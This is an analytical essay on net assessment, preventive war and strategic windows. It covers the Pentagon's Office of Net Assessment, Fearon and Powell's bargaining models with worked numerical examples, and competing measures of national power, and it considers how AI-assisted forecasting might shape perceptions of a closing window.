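# AI-assisted net assessment and the perception of closing strategic windows

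## Net assessment, preventive war and strategic windows

Net assessment compares the military strength of two or more rivals, including each side's trends and weaknesses and the likely future balance between them. Governments use it to plan forces and budgets years ahead. It can also influence decisions about war, because a government that expects a rival to overtake it may conclude that it would do better to fight soon than to fight later. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of the measuring and projecting, but it is unclear whether this strengthens or weakens the pressure to attack early.

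An invented case shows how the pressure arises. The defence staff of a mid-sized country tells the president that the country has a 65 per cent chance of winning a war today against a neighbour that claims one of its border provinces. The staff expects that chance to fall to 50 per cent in three years and 35 per cent in five, because the neighbour's economy is growing faster and it has ordered new aircraft and missiles. The neighbour has made no threat, and its government promises to leave the province alone. But nobody can hold a later government to that promise once the neighbour has the stronger army, which theorists call the commitment problem. The president can start a war this year, buy weapons, look for allies, offer a settlement while her country still has the advantage, or wait and hope that the staff is wrong.

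The gap between today's estimate of 65 per cent and the fifth-year estimate of 35 per cent creates pressure to attack even if nobody wants a war. The staff can check only the first figure against present evidence. If the staff's honest range for the fifth year is 20 to 60 per cent, the balance may hardly change, and a president who attacks because of the central estimate is relying on a guess.

### Comparing two sides

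A net assessment analyses both sides together, whereas ordinary military intelligence focuses on the rival. An intelligence service may correctly report that a rival has 500 missiles within range of the country's air bases. How dangerous that is depends largely on how many bases the country has, how strong its aircraft shelters are, how many missiles its defences can shoot down and how quickly its crews can repair a runway. Analysts who study only the rival lack these facts, and the armed services that have them may be reluctant to reveal their own weaknesses.

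Defense Directive 5111.11 required the Director of Net Assessment to compare the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American capabilities and military potential with those of other countries, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026). Military potential means what a country could turn into military strength, such as its factories, population and science, rather than the forces it already has. The purpose was to identify opportunities as well as emerging or future threats. A staff with that task looks for periods when its own side is ahead as well as periods when it is behind.

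### The Office of Net Assessment

The directive applied only to the Office of Net Assessment, which the Nixon administration created in 1973 with Andrew Marshall in charge. Marshall came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force, and ran the office under eight presidents until January 2015. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked for him, described the office in an article carried by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, an amount that people in the Pentagon call "budget dust". For each military competition, the staff worked out where the two sides stood, what the trends were, and where each side had an advantage. Marshall wanted them to be relentlessly sceptical.

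The studies looked 20 to 30 years ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). They looked that far because a new bomber or submarine takes a decade or more to develop and then serves for several decades, so a defence secretary can do little about next year's military balance but a good deal about the balance in twenty years. A single prediction that far ahead is nearly useless, though, because the outcome depends on choices that neither side has made yet, and a figure alone doesn't show the assumptions behind it.

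Marshall therefore treated the work as diagnosis. His staff described the competition and left the choice of policy to the secretary. Their diagnoses often pointed to remedies far short of war. Marshall argued, for instance, that American bombers were worth having partly because they would lead the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences along its enormous border, leaving less money for offensive forces. Explaining why a balance is getting worse can reduce the pressure to attack early. A secretary who is told only that the fleet will lose after 2031 has a deadline but no way to remove it. If the assessment also shows that the naval balance is worsening because the rival has more shipyards, the secretary can respond by building shipyards.

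How well the method worked is hard to establish. Krepinevich credits the office with anticipating, by several decades, the return of great-power competition and the growth of China's military challenge, but he is a former staff member and was writing in the office's defence. Most of the remaining record is not public. The New York Times (2025) quoted the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that many of the studies were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many of the office's assessments over forty years were right. Its open-ended diagnoses were also hard to score, because a test of calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen) requires stated probabilities.

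That made the office easy to attack. The New York Times noted that it did high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do, and that this work sometimes brought the military no tangible or immediate result. Ashton Carter, who became defence secretary the month after Marshall retired, wanted more work on near-term threats alongside the long studies. In May 2015 he appointed James Baker, a retired air force officer, to run the office. On 7 February 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the Pentagon still needed the office. Breaking Defense reported that Grassley suspected financial waste and wanted information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007.

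Hegseth signed the order to "disestablish" the office on 13 March 2025. He reassigned its civilian staff, returned its military staff to their services and ended its research contracts. In the same memo, he gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office to match his own priorities. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying much the same. Cutting waste may not have been the only motive. The day after the order, a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Yang Zi, in a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, took this as confirmation that politics had at least partly driven the closure.

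The office's current status is less clear than its closure. On 24 October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored it in a downgraded form, reportedly with a smaller budget. Yet a list of senior posts from the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, current to August 2026, still puts the Director of Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions", names nobody after Baker and doesn't mention a restoration. The two accounts can both be true, because the list covers senior officials, is not presented as complete, and includes under the same heading a privacy post that Hegseth demoted in October 2025 but did not abolish. Most likely, a smaller office exists, but its head no longer has Marshall's standing as a principal adviser to the secretary. The office would then have lost part of its function even if it kept the same analysts, because Marshall's sceptical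 diagnoses went straight to the person who made the decisions.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes the enemy will strike within hours or days. Both involve striking first, and politicians often use the terms interchangeably, but they depend on different reasoning and different information.

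Israel has launched both preemptive and preventive attacks. On 5 June 1967, after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to attack, but the Israeli government believed it faced danger within days, and the attack is the usual textbook example of preemption. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time and was not preparing to attack Israel, but the Israeli government feared what Iraq might be able to do years later. The raid was a single strike rather than a war, but its logic was preventive.

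A government considering preemption needs warning signs such as troop movements, alert levels and intercepted orders. If the troops return to barracks, it no longer has a reason to attack. A government considering preventive war relies on a projection of economic growth, arms production and technology. No troop movement will refute that projection, so the motive lasts as long as the leaders believe it. Net assessment looks years or decades ahead and therefore bears mainly on preventive war.

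Governments also have a reason to blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive war. Many international lawyers accept a narrow right to strike first against an imminent attack, but few accept a right to strike first against a distant one. In 2002 and 2003 the United States government defended the coming invasion of Iraq as preemptive. By the definitions above it was a preventive war, because the danger the government described lay mostly in weapons that Iraq might acquire or pass on in the future.

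### Windows of opportunity and of vulnerability

A strategic window is a limited period in which a state is either stronger than it will be later (a window of opportunity) or weaker (a window of vulnerability).

The United States had a window of opportunity from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and ended the American monopoly. Everyone involved expected the monopoly to end, and some Americans argued for a showdown before it did, but President Truman did not attack. The best-known window of vulnerability is also American. In the late 1970s some analysts warned that accurate new Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in their silos, and that the country would stay exposed until its own new weapons arrived well into the 1980s. Ronald Reagan made the warning part of his 1980 campaign. In 1983 a commission under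 Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, advised against judging the silos in isolation, since an attack on them would leave American submarines at sea intact, and the Soviet Union could not easily strike silos and bomber bases at the same moment. The alarm had come from comparing one part of each side's forces, and the window looked much smaller when the forces were compared as a whole.

A state with a window of opportunity has a reason to act before it closes, while a state with a window of vulnerability has a reason to get through it safely, by arming quickly, hiding its weakness, finding a protector or avoiding quarrels. Often the same period is an opportunity for one state and a vulnerability for the other. The president in the invented case has about three years in which she is more likely to win than to lose, and her neighbour is vulnerable during that time. If the neighbour's government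 learns what her staff has told her, it may speed up its arms purchases, which would shorten the period and make her dilemma worse.

Leaders act on the strategic windows they perceive, which may not exist. A state can go to war because it expects a decline that would never have come, or fail to notice a real one.

### Where AI enters

AI can assist a net assessment in at least four ways, and they affect different parts of the work.

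Statistical models are the oldest tools for AI-assisted net assessment. They take measurable quantities from past cases, such as spending, troop numbers and economic output, find how these correlated with victory or defeat, and apply the pattern to two current rivals. Soviet intelligence was running a broadly similar computer model of relative power by the early 1980s.

Forecasting by language models is much more recent. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can answer questions, write reports and act as an agent. An analyst can ask one for the probability that the neighbour will have 200 modern aircraft by 2031, ask several other models the same question and average the answers. Each forecast costs little, so a staff that used to produce one a year can have a new one every morning.

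In a simulation, a program plays out a war or a crisis many times under varying assumptions, sometimes with language models in the roles of governments or commanders. If the home side wins 650 of 1,000 runs, the staff can report a 65 per cent chance of winning. That figure applies to a real war only to the extent that the simulation's assumptions do.

The last form, the AI-written intelligence report, may contain no forecast. A language model drafts a summary of intercepted messages, foreign newspapers and notes on satellite photographs for an official to read. The summary's selection of facts and its wording can change how the official sees the military balance, even when nobody has changed an estimate. For example, the draft might leave out the neighbour's shortage of pilots or turn "may" into "will".

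Autonomous drones and AI targeting systems change the military balance itself, whereas the tools above change what leaders believe about it.

### From measurement to decision

Leaders considering war measure the two armies, forecast how the balance between them will change, judge whether they face a deadline for acting, and decide whether to fight. AI can influence any of these four steps, and it may make war more likely at one and less likely at another.

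At the measurement step, the president's staff counts the neighbour's aircraft and judges how good they are. Some of what the staff needs is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Photographs of an airfield don't show how well the pilots fly, or whether the neighbour's government would fight on after losing the first battle. Better sensors and faster analysis might show that the neighbour is weaker than the staff had feared, and then the problem may disappear before anyone makes a forecast.

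The forecast extends the measurements into the future, and its errors grow the further ahead it goes. The neighbour's economy may slow, its aircraft may arrive late, and the president's own government may respond in ways the staff did not include in the forecast.

The perceived deadline is the step that people most easily overlook. In the staff's figures, the chance of victory falls from 65 per cent to 35 per cent over five years, with no moment at which the war becomes unwinnable, so somebody has to choose a threshold. If the president's advisers settle on 50 per cent, they can tell her that she has three years. An error of eight points would be modest for an estimate of this kind, but it would move that date considerably. Assuming straight lines between the staff's figures, the chance of victory falls below 50 per cent after about four years if all the figures are eight points too low,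 and after about seventeen months if they are eight points too high. A president who hears "three years" is unlikely to picture a range that wide, and software that prints a precise date with every update could make the range still harder to see.

When deciding whether to attack, the president weighs the deadline against everything else she knows, including the cost of the war, the allies she might gain or lose, the price of new aircraft and the terms the neighbour might accept. She may believe every figure in the report and still not attack, because by those figures she has a 35 per cent chance of not winning a war this year.

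## How an expected loss of power can lead to war

The president in the invented case has a reason to fight this year. Her neighbour would probably lose, so it might offer her concessions to prevent the war. If they were generous enough, both countries would avoid the damage of a war. A theory of preventive war has to explain why no offer is generous enough.

### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people, costs money and often ruins part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both governments would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever result the war produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated the question of why governments fight anyway as the central puzzle about war.

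Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each side, whoever wins. The first state can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and the second can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses, so it exists whenever fighting causes losses. A government may well gain more from war than from leaving things as they are, but that alone doesn't explain a war, since some bargain would leave both sides better off than fighting.

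This way of thinking about war is now standard. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that in widely used textbooks it has replaced the older picture of states pursuing victory.

Fearon concluded that bargaining between rational governments is likely to fail mainly because they have private information and an incentive to bluff about it, or because they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. He thought a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, was possible but less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even an indivisible province leaves room for a bargain. The two states could award it by lottery, giving each the same odds it would have in a war, and both would avoid the destruction of war. But the loser of the lottery might fight anyway, so the obstacle is again that the states cannot commit to a deal.

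### Why promises fail

Fearon found the usual explanation of preventive war incomplete. It holds that a declining state attacks now because it fears that the rising state will attack later. But the rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it should be willing to offer its rival concessions now and more in later years.

This year the rising state can concede, at most, everything in dispute. If that is not enough, it must also promise concessions in later years, when it will have the strength and the incentive to demand them back, and no court or police force can make it keep the promise. The declining state, knowing this, can do better by attacking before the balance changes, even if the two governments understand each other's aims perfectly, agree on every military estimate and both dislike war.

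In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to strongly influence American policy, even though it would not have invaded the United States. Fearon interprets the war for Kuwait as an attempt to prevent Iraq from gaining that influence. A state can have this fear even if its rival will not overtake it. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that even a limited shift in power can reduce the stronger state's bargaining leverage and provoke a military response.

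Some concessions make the problem worse because they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell showed that preemptive attacks can arise in a similar way. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to take that advantage, which amounts to a shift in power within hours.

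### The condition for war

A simple model shows how large the decline has to be. Two states can divide a disputed stake in any proportion, and holding all of it is worth 1 a year. The declining state wins a war today with probability *p* and a war in any later year with probability *p* − *D*. The winner keeps the whole stake for good. Both governments value next year's benefits at a fraction *d* of this year's, so holding the whole stake for ever is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*). Fighting a war causes a one-time loss of *a* for the declining state and *b* for the rising state.

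If the declining state attacks today, it can expect

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *a*

If it waits, the most it can have this year is the entire stake, worth 1. From next year the rising state can fight on its improved odds, which is worth (1 − *p* + *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *b* to it, and it will not settle for less. The declining state can get no more than what remains of the total:

1/(1 − *d*) − [(1 − *p* + *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *b*] = (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) + *b*

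That lies a year ahead, so its value today is *d* times as much. The best peace the declining state could possibly obtain is therefore worth

1 + *d*(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) + *db*

It attacks if war is worth more than this. Setting the value of war above the value of the best peace, and subtracting *dp*/(1 − *d*) from both sides, leaves *p* − *a* on one side and 1 − *dD*/(1 − *d*) + *db* on the other. Rearranged, the condition for war is

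*dD*/(1 − *d*) > (1 − *p*) + *a* + *db*

The left side is the present value of what the declining state loses by waiting, which is a share *D* of the stake in every later year. The right side is what the rising state can use to offset that loss. It can give up the part of this year's stake beyond the share *p* that matches the declining state's present strength, and the two states save the costs of war.

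With *p* = 0.6, *d* = 0.9 and *a* = *b* = 1, holding the stake for ever is worth 10, and a war costs each side as much as the stake yields in a year. Attacking today is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to the declining state. The condition becomes 9*D* > 2.3, so war follows if *D* exceeds about 0.256. If the declining state expects its chance of winning to drop from 60 to 40 per cent, peace is worth at most 5.5 and a deal can hold. If it expects a drop to 30 per cent, peace is worth at most 4.6, and it attacks.

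Powell showed more generally that bargaining must break down when what one side can secure by fighting rises, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace would preserve. Substituting the war values above into his condition gives the same inequality. Multiplying that inequality by 1 − *d* gives the version in Powell (2004), *The Inefficient Use of Power*, where the costs of war recur every year.

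The figure of 0.256 depends heavily on two modelling choices. The calculation gives the declining state all the savings from avoiding war, whereas in Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands and keeps the savings. With the same numbers, his condition for war is met once *D* exceeds about 0.056, a fall from 60 per cent to a little over 54. When *D* is between the two thresholds, a workable division exists, but the states will reach it only if the rising state leaves enough of the savings to its rival.

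The other choice is how to model the cost of war. Powell warned that a one-time cost becomes trivial when governments are very patient. At *d* = 0.99, holding the stake for ever is worth 100 but a war still costs only 1, so an expected fall of 2.4 percentage points is enough to cause war. He thought it more natural to assume that war destroys a fixed share of the stake. If that share is a fifth, very patient states fight only over a fall of more than 25 points. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of each effect than for any particular threshold.

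It also treats each state as a single decision-maker who cares about average outcomes, and assumes both sides know all the figures. Real leaders may suffer little of a war's harm themselves, which lowers *a* for the person deciding. Powell describes a ruling faction that fights because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

The assumption that victory settles the dispute for good may also be wrong. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If a beaten rival can rearm, the winner has only gained time. In the worked example, holding the stake securely for ten years is worth about 6.5, compared with 10 for holding it permanently, so a leader who expects the rival to recover has less reason to attack.

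### When the decline is only probable

Now suppose nobody is sure that the shift will come. With probability *q*, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 20 per cent next year. Otherwise it stays at 60 per cent. The other figures are unchanged.

From next year onwards, the best peace is worth 3 to the declining state if the shift arrives and 7 if it does not. Adding this year's stake and discounting the rest makes the best peace worth 7.3 − 3.6*q*, while a war today is still worth 5. The declining state therefore attacks if *q* is above roughly 0.64. The best peace is worth 5.5 at *q* = 0.5 and 4.78 at *q* = 0.7.

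Raising the staff's forecast from 50 to 70 per cent is thus enough to move the state from peace to war, though neither army has changed and the rival has done nothing. Even if 70 per cent is the correct probability, three in ten such wars would be fought to prevent a rise that would never have happened. Knowing that the forecast is wrong does not help the rival unless it can convince the other side.

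The size of a revision matters less than whether it crosses the threshold. In this example, moving from 20 to 40 per cent changes nothing, and neither does moving from 75 to 95, but a government at 63 per cent is close enough to the threshold that an ordinary revision could carry it across. Powell's 2004 condition covers this case because it uses the expected size of the shift. The calculation assumes that leaders respond only to averages and that both sides can see next year whether the shift has occurred.

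### Costs, speed and bargains over power

Higher war costs make an attack less attractive at any level of expected decline. In the worked example, once *a* exceeds 4.1 (about four years' worth of the stake), the declining state will not attack even if it expects no chance of winning next year. Nuclear retaliation would push the cost far beyond that for almost any stake. A rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability) is therefore a poor target for preventive war. A declining state that has this capability too has less to fear from waiting, because its rival could not gain from a war either.

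A state's approach to nuclear weapons makes war more likely, because the weapons deter attack only once they work. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Iran with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States without alarming it militarily. Iran was not gaining economically, but acquiring a bomb would make it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

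In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying permanently ready to inflict greater losses than it suffered might drive the country to war or to dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Eisenhower did not start such a war, but Powell quotes the letter to show that decline is not the only pressure towards an early war. If deterring a rival indefinitely is expensive, peace is worth less, and a government may be tempted to end the threat permanently by going to war.

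The speed of a shift matters because a slow shift gives the rising state more years to make concessions while it is still weak. The table uses the figures from the worked example and changes only the expected path.

| Declining state's chance of winning, year by year | Value of attacking now | Value of the best possible peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 30% | 5 | 4.6 | War |
| 60%, 50%, 40%, then 30% | 5 | 5.6 | A deal can hold |
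| 60%, 40%, then 20% | 5 | 4.3 | War |

In the last row, the two yearly falls of 20 points are together enough for war, though neither would be alone. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, proved more generally that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause war, sometimes after a delay. Analysts who look only at next year's change can therefore underestimate the risk of war.

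By the same arithmetic, the president in the invented case does not need to fight, even though her country's chance of winning a war is expected to fall from 65 to 35 per cent over five years. Her country already holds the province. With the costs and discount factor used here, keeping it for five years and then conceding part of it could be worth almost 6.8 to her, compared with 5.5 for a war now.

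Powell suggested that economic growth usually shifts the military balance too slowly to cause war in this way, though he added that it is very hard to find realistic numbers for such a simple model. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, which summarises his work with Alexandre Debs, Monteiro argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, and that these shifts lead to preventive war only when the other side is uncertain whether the investment is being made.

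Governments can bargain over a shift in power if it comes from decisions they can change. Fearon mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) modeled it in *Bargaining over power*. In his basic model, two states negotiate over both the disputed territory and the resources that determine who would win a war, and war never occurs, however large the shift would have been. If a rising state gives up some of its future strength now, its rival no longer has to trust a promise, because the rising state will lack the means to break it.

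Governments have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilt French navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Catherine II's victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria so much that Russia sought to compensate it, and in 1772 Russia, Austria and Prussia took territory from Poland. None of these cases proves that war would otherwise have followed. Chadefaux argues that successful restraint is more common than the record suggests, because a government that expects a hostile reaction may never begin to arm. The argument is plausible but hard to test.

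Some sources of strength cannot be negotiated. A state cannot hand over its army's morale or experience, or acquire half of a first nuclear weapon. Chadefaux also doubts that China would reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Growth pays for schools and pensions as well as ships, so a rising state loses far more by giving it up than by scrapping a ship. He found that bargaining can fail in such cases if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it will then refuse the large early concessions that peace requires.

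### Deep and inevitable decline

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the strongest military power when it expects to decline. A rising state has little reason to attack, because it can get what it wants more easily by waiting. When there are several great powers, the declining state needs a marked military lead before it attacks, since the others may combine against it. When there are only two, it may attack when they are roughly equal, and occasionally when it is the weaker.

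War becomes more likely, in his account, when leaders see the decline as both deep and inevitable. He therefore separates military power from economic power and from potential power, which a state has yet to develop. A country that has fallen behind in tanks can build more if it has the larger economy. If a country has the best army but a much smaller economy, it has no comparable remedy, so its leaders have more reason to expect the decline to continue.

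Copeland and Fearon disagree about what the declining state fears. Copeland's leaders seek security and cannot be sure what the rising state will want in future, while the leaders in Fearon's model know exactly what it wants and still fight. Good evidence that the rising state has peaceful intentions should therefore reassure the leaders Copeland describes. It would not reassure those in Fearon's model, who expect even a peaceful state to drive a harder bargain once it is stronger.

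Copeland reports that a declining great power brought on each of seven major wars before 1900, and that the state that foresaw its own decline started each key crisis of the early Cold War. Lists of wars and crises leave out the states that declined without fighting, so they cannot show how dangerous decline usually is.

A common objection is that leaders rarely see decline as certain, since long forecasts are unreliable. Leaders often disagree even about the current balance of power. In February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Copeland addresses part of this objection by treating temporary swings in power as a limit on how a rational state responds to decline.

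In the model, with the figures used here, war follows when the probability of the decline multiplied by its size exceeds 0.256. A fall from 60 per cent to zero would justify an attack at a probability of 43 per cent. A fall of 30 points would need a probability of 85 per cent, and a fall of 20 points would not be enough even if it were certain. Leaders can thus attack over a decline they think less likely than not, if it would be very deep.

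The objection is stronger when leaders expect a warning. Suppose the declining state will learn next year whether the shift is coming, and will still have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war then. A war next year would have a present value of 4.5, so however probable the shift is, waiting is better than attacking now if the state holds more than half the stake in the meantime. A president can therefore safely doubt her staff's forecast if she believes they will see the danger in time, but not if she has been told that this is the last safe year.

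## How relative power is measured and projected

The staff in the invented case told its president that the country had a 65 per cent chance of winning a war, and the bargaining model also starts from a probability of victory. Nobody can observe that probability, so analysts count resources such as soldiers, steel and income, and then assume or estimate how those resources affect the chance of winning.

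### The Composite Index of National Capability

Academic research mostly relies on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from Correlates of War, a long-running project on the causes of war. The current edition of the data, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. For each year, the index averages a state's share of the world total across six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state with 12 per cent of the world's military spending, 6 per cent of its soldiers, 9 per cent of its energy use, 15 per cent of its steel, 8 per cent of its city dwellers and 4 per cent of its people scores 0.09.

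The equal weights are a convention. One percent of the world's steel counts as much as one percent of its military spending, in both 1880 and 2020. A single wrong entry can also greatly distort a score. An early edition listed 15.2 million soldiers for Russia in 2000 instead of about one million. When Correlates of War corrected that value, one of 72,000, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

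### Income, spending and what is left over

A codebook from the Korbel School at the University of Denver lists CINC and the size of the economy as the two most popular measures of power in quantitative research. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Analysts can convert it at market exchange rates, which reflect what the country could buy abroad, or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. Purchasing power parity makes poorer countries' economies look larger, because wages and many goods are cheaper there. A Chinese soldier or shipyard welder costs far less than an American one, so the choice of conversion matters a good deal.

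Military spending measures what a state puts into its armed forces, not the capability it gets. Kitchen (2026) notes in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement raise the figure without adding capability, and that one year's spending leaves out weapons the state bought earlier. GDP can change simply because a state revises its statistical methods. When Nigeria did so in 2014, its GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight, and a formula based on GDP would have shown the country's power almost doubling.

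Even a country's military spending can be uncertain. For 2022, the Chinese government announced a defence budget of roughly $230 billion. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI, which adds items outside the official budget, estimated $292 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, who also adjusted for lower Chinese prices, estimated $711 billion.

Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), objected to all gross measures of power. A country with a billion poor people may have a large economy, but it uses most of what it produces to feed, police and protect them. Beckley argued that analysts should deduct those costs. Because good data on them are scarce, he proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person as a rough substitute. If two countries each have a GDP of $5 trillion, but one has 100 million people and the other has a billion, this formula rates the smaller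 country as ten times as strong. Beckley found that net measures predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross ones did.

The formula is used in applied work, but has had little influence so far. Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) projects its result nine years ahead, using purchasing power parity, and that projection makes up 0.83 per cent of the institute's overall power index. The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes a related measure, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) calculate by subtracting what a population needs for bare subsistence from GDP.

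### Learning the weights from past disputes

None of these formulas was fitted to predict who would win, which is what a president wants to know. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the usual CINC-based measure, the capability ratio, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes. The ratio is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores, so two equal states each get 0.5. They found that its predictions were "barely better than random guessing".

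Kenkel and Carroll then built a replacement for the CINC score, using machine-learning models to weight its six components based on the outcomes of past disputes. According to their replication notes, many historical values were missing, so they first filled the gaps several times with plausible numbers, a technique called multiple imputation. They trained a range of models on each completed data set and combined the predictions. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score gives the chance that one state would prevail over another if the two came into conflict. Because each component enters separately, the models can learn, for example, that steel production matters less than military spending, or that troop numbers matter only in combination with something else.

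The new score predicted dispute outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, but the ratio was a very poor baseline. If the ratio removed 1 per cent of the error of an uninformed guess, a tenfold improvement would remove about 10 per cent. Carroll and Kenkel also put their score into 18 earlier studies that had used the standard measure as a control, and it usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models.

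This measure comes closest of those here to the *p* of the bargaining model, but a war planner should be wary of using it that way. Most militarised disputes are threats, shows of force or skirmishes, and many end with no clear winner. A state that expects to lose often gives way before any dispute begins, so the data omit its case. The score also describes the present, so projecting it requires forecasting all six components for both countries.

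### Is China ahead of the United States?

*The Balance of Power and War* reports that measures of power correlate strongly, so the choice among them seldom changes a research result much. This is unsurprising across nearly 200 countries, because any sensible measure ranks Germany above Malta. But preventive war concerns rivals of similar strength, and which of them ranks higher can depend on the measure. The table compares China with the United States, using the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates for GDP and SIPRI's figures for military spending.

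| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC, 2012 | about 157 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | about 134 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | about 63 |
| GDP × GDP per person, purchasing power parity, 2025 | about 44 |
| Military spending at market exchange rates, 2024 | about 31 |

Much of China's lead on CINC comes from steel. China made nearly half the world's steel in 2012, which added almost 0.08 to its score, more than half of the American total of 0.14. An American official who trusts the first two rows would conclude that the window closed years ago, while one who trusts the last two would conclude that it is wide open.

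Kitchen thinks it is a mistake to look for the one right measure of power, because different kinds of resources have no common unit, few convert easily into one another, and their value depends on what a state wants to do and to whom. He recommends assessing each field of competition separately and asking whether rank, the size of the gap, or the distance from the leader matters there. A gap in shipbuilding may matter a great deal, while a state that is far behind in nuclear weapons can still have a second-strike capability.

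### How a trend becomes a date

Suppose a rival has 70 per cent of one's own power and grows faster by *g* a year, with growth compounding continuously. After *t* years the ratio between the two is 0.7 × e^(*gt*). Parity comes when that equals 1, so

*t* = ln(1/0.7)/*g* ≈ 0.357/*g*

| Rival's growth advantage | Years to parity |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 12 |
| 2 percentage points | 18 |
| 1 percentage point | 36 |
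| None | Never |

If an analyst estimates the rival's growth advantage at 2 percentage points, the forecast date is 18 years away, but an error of one point in either direction gives a range of 12 to 36 years. Overestimating the rival's growth by a point makes the true date 18 years later than the forecast, while underestimating it by a point makes it only six years earlier. A leader who attacks to beat the forecast date may therefore have had far more time than she thought.

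The time a rival needs to catch up also depends on the starting ratio. With a 2-point growth advantage, a rival at 63 per cent needs 23 years and one at 76 per cent needs 14. The choice of measure changes both the starting ratio and the speed of catching up. Beckley's formula in effect squares GDP and divides by population, so if both populations grow at the same rate, a 2-point advantage in GDP growth becomes a 4-point advantage in the growth of power. On that measure China, starting from 44 per cent, would draw level in about 21 years.

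Estimates of China's growth in 2024 differ by more than two percentage points. The Chinese statistics office reported 5.0 per cent, while the American economy grew by 2.8 per cent. If that 2.2-point advantage lasted, China's economy would go from 63 per cent of the size of America's to parity in about 21 years. The Rhodium Group, a research firm in New York, put China's growth at between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent. On those figures, China did not gain on the United States, and extending the trend gives no date for parity.

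Published forecasts have moved about as much as the formula implies. In December 2020 the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, predicted that China would have the world's largest economy at market exchange rates in 2028. It moved the date to 2030 a year later, and to 2036 the year after that. China's GDP reached about three-quarters of America's in 2021, then fell to under two-thirds, mainly because of exchange rates and different inflation rates. A better forecaster, human or machine, could reduce the error in *g*, but the date would still depend on which kind of power the forecaster chose to extrapolate.

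Parity is also an arbitrary endpoint, because two countries with equal economies do not necessarily have equal chances in a war, especially one fought near one side's coast.

### What the indices leave out

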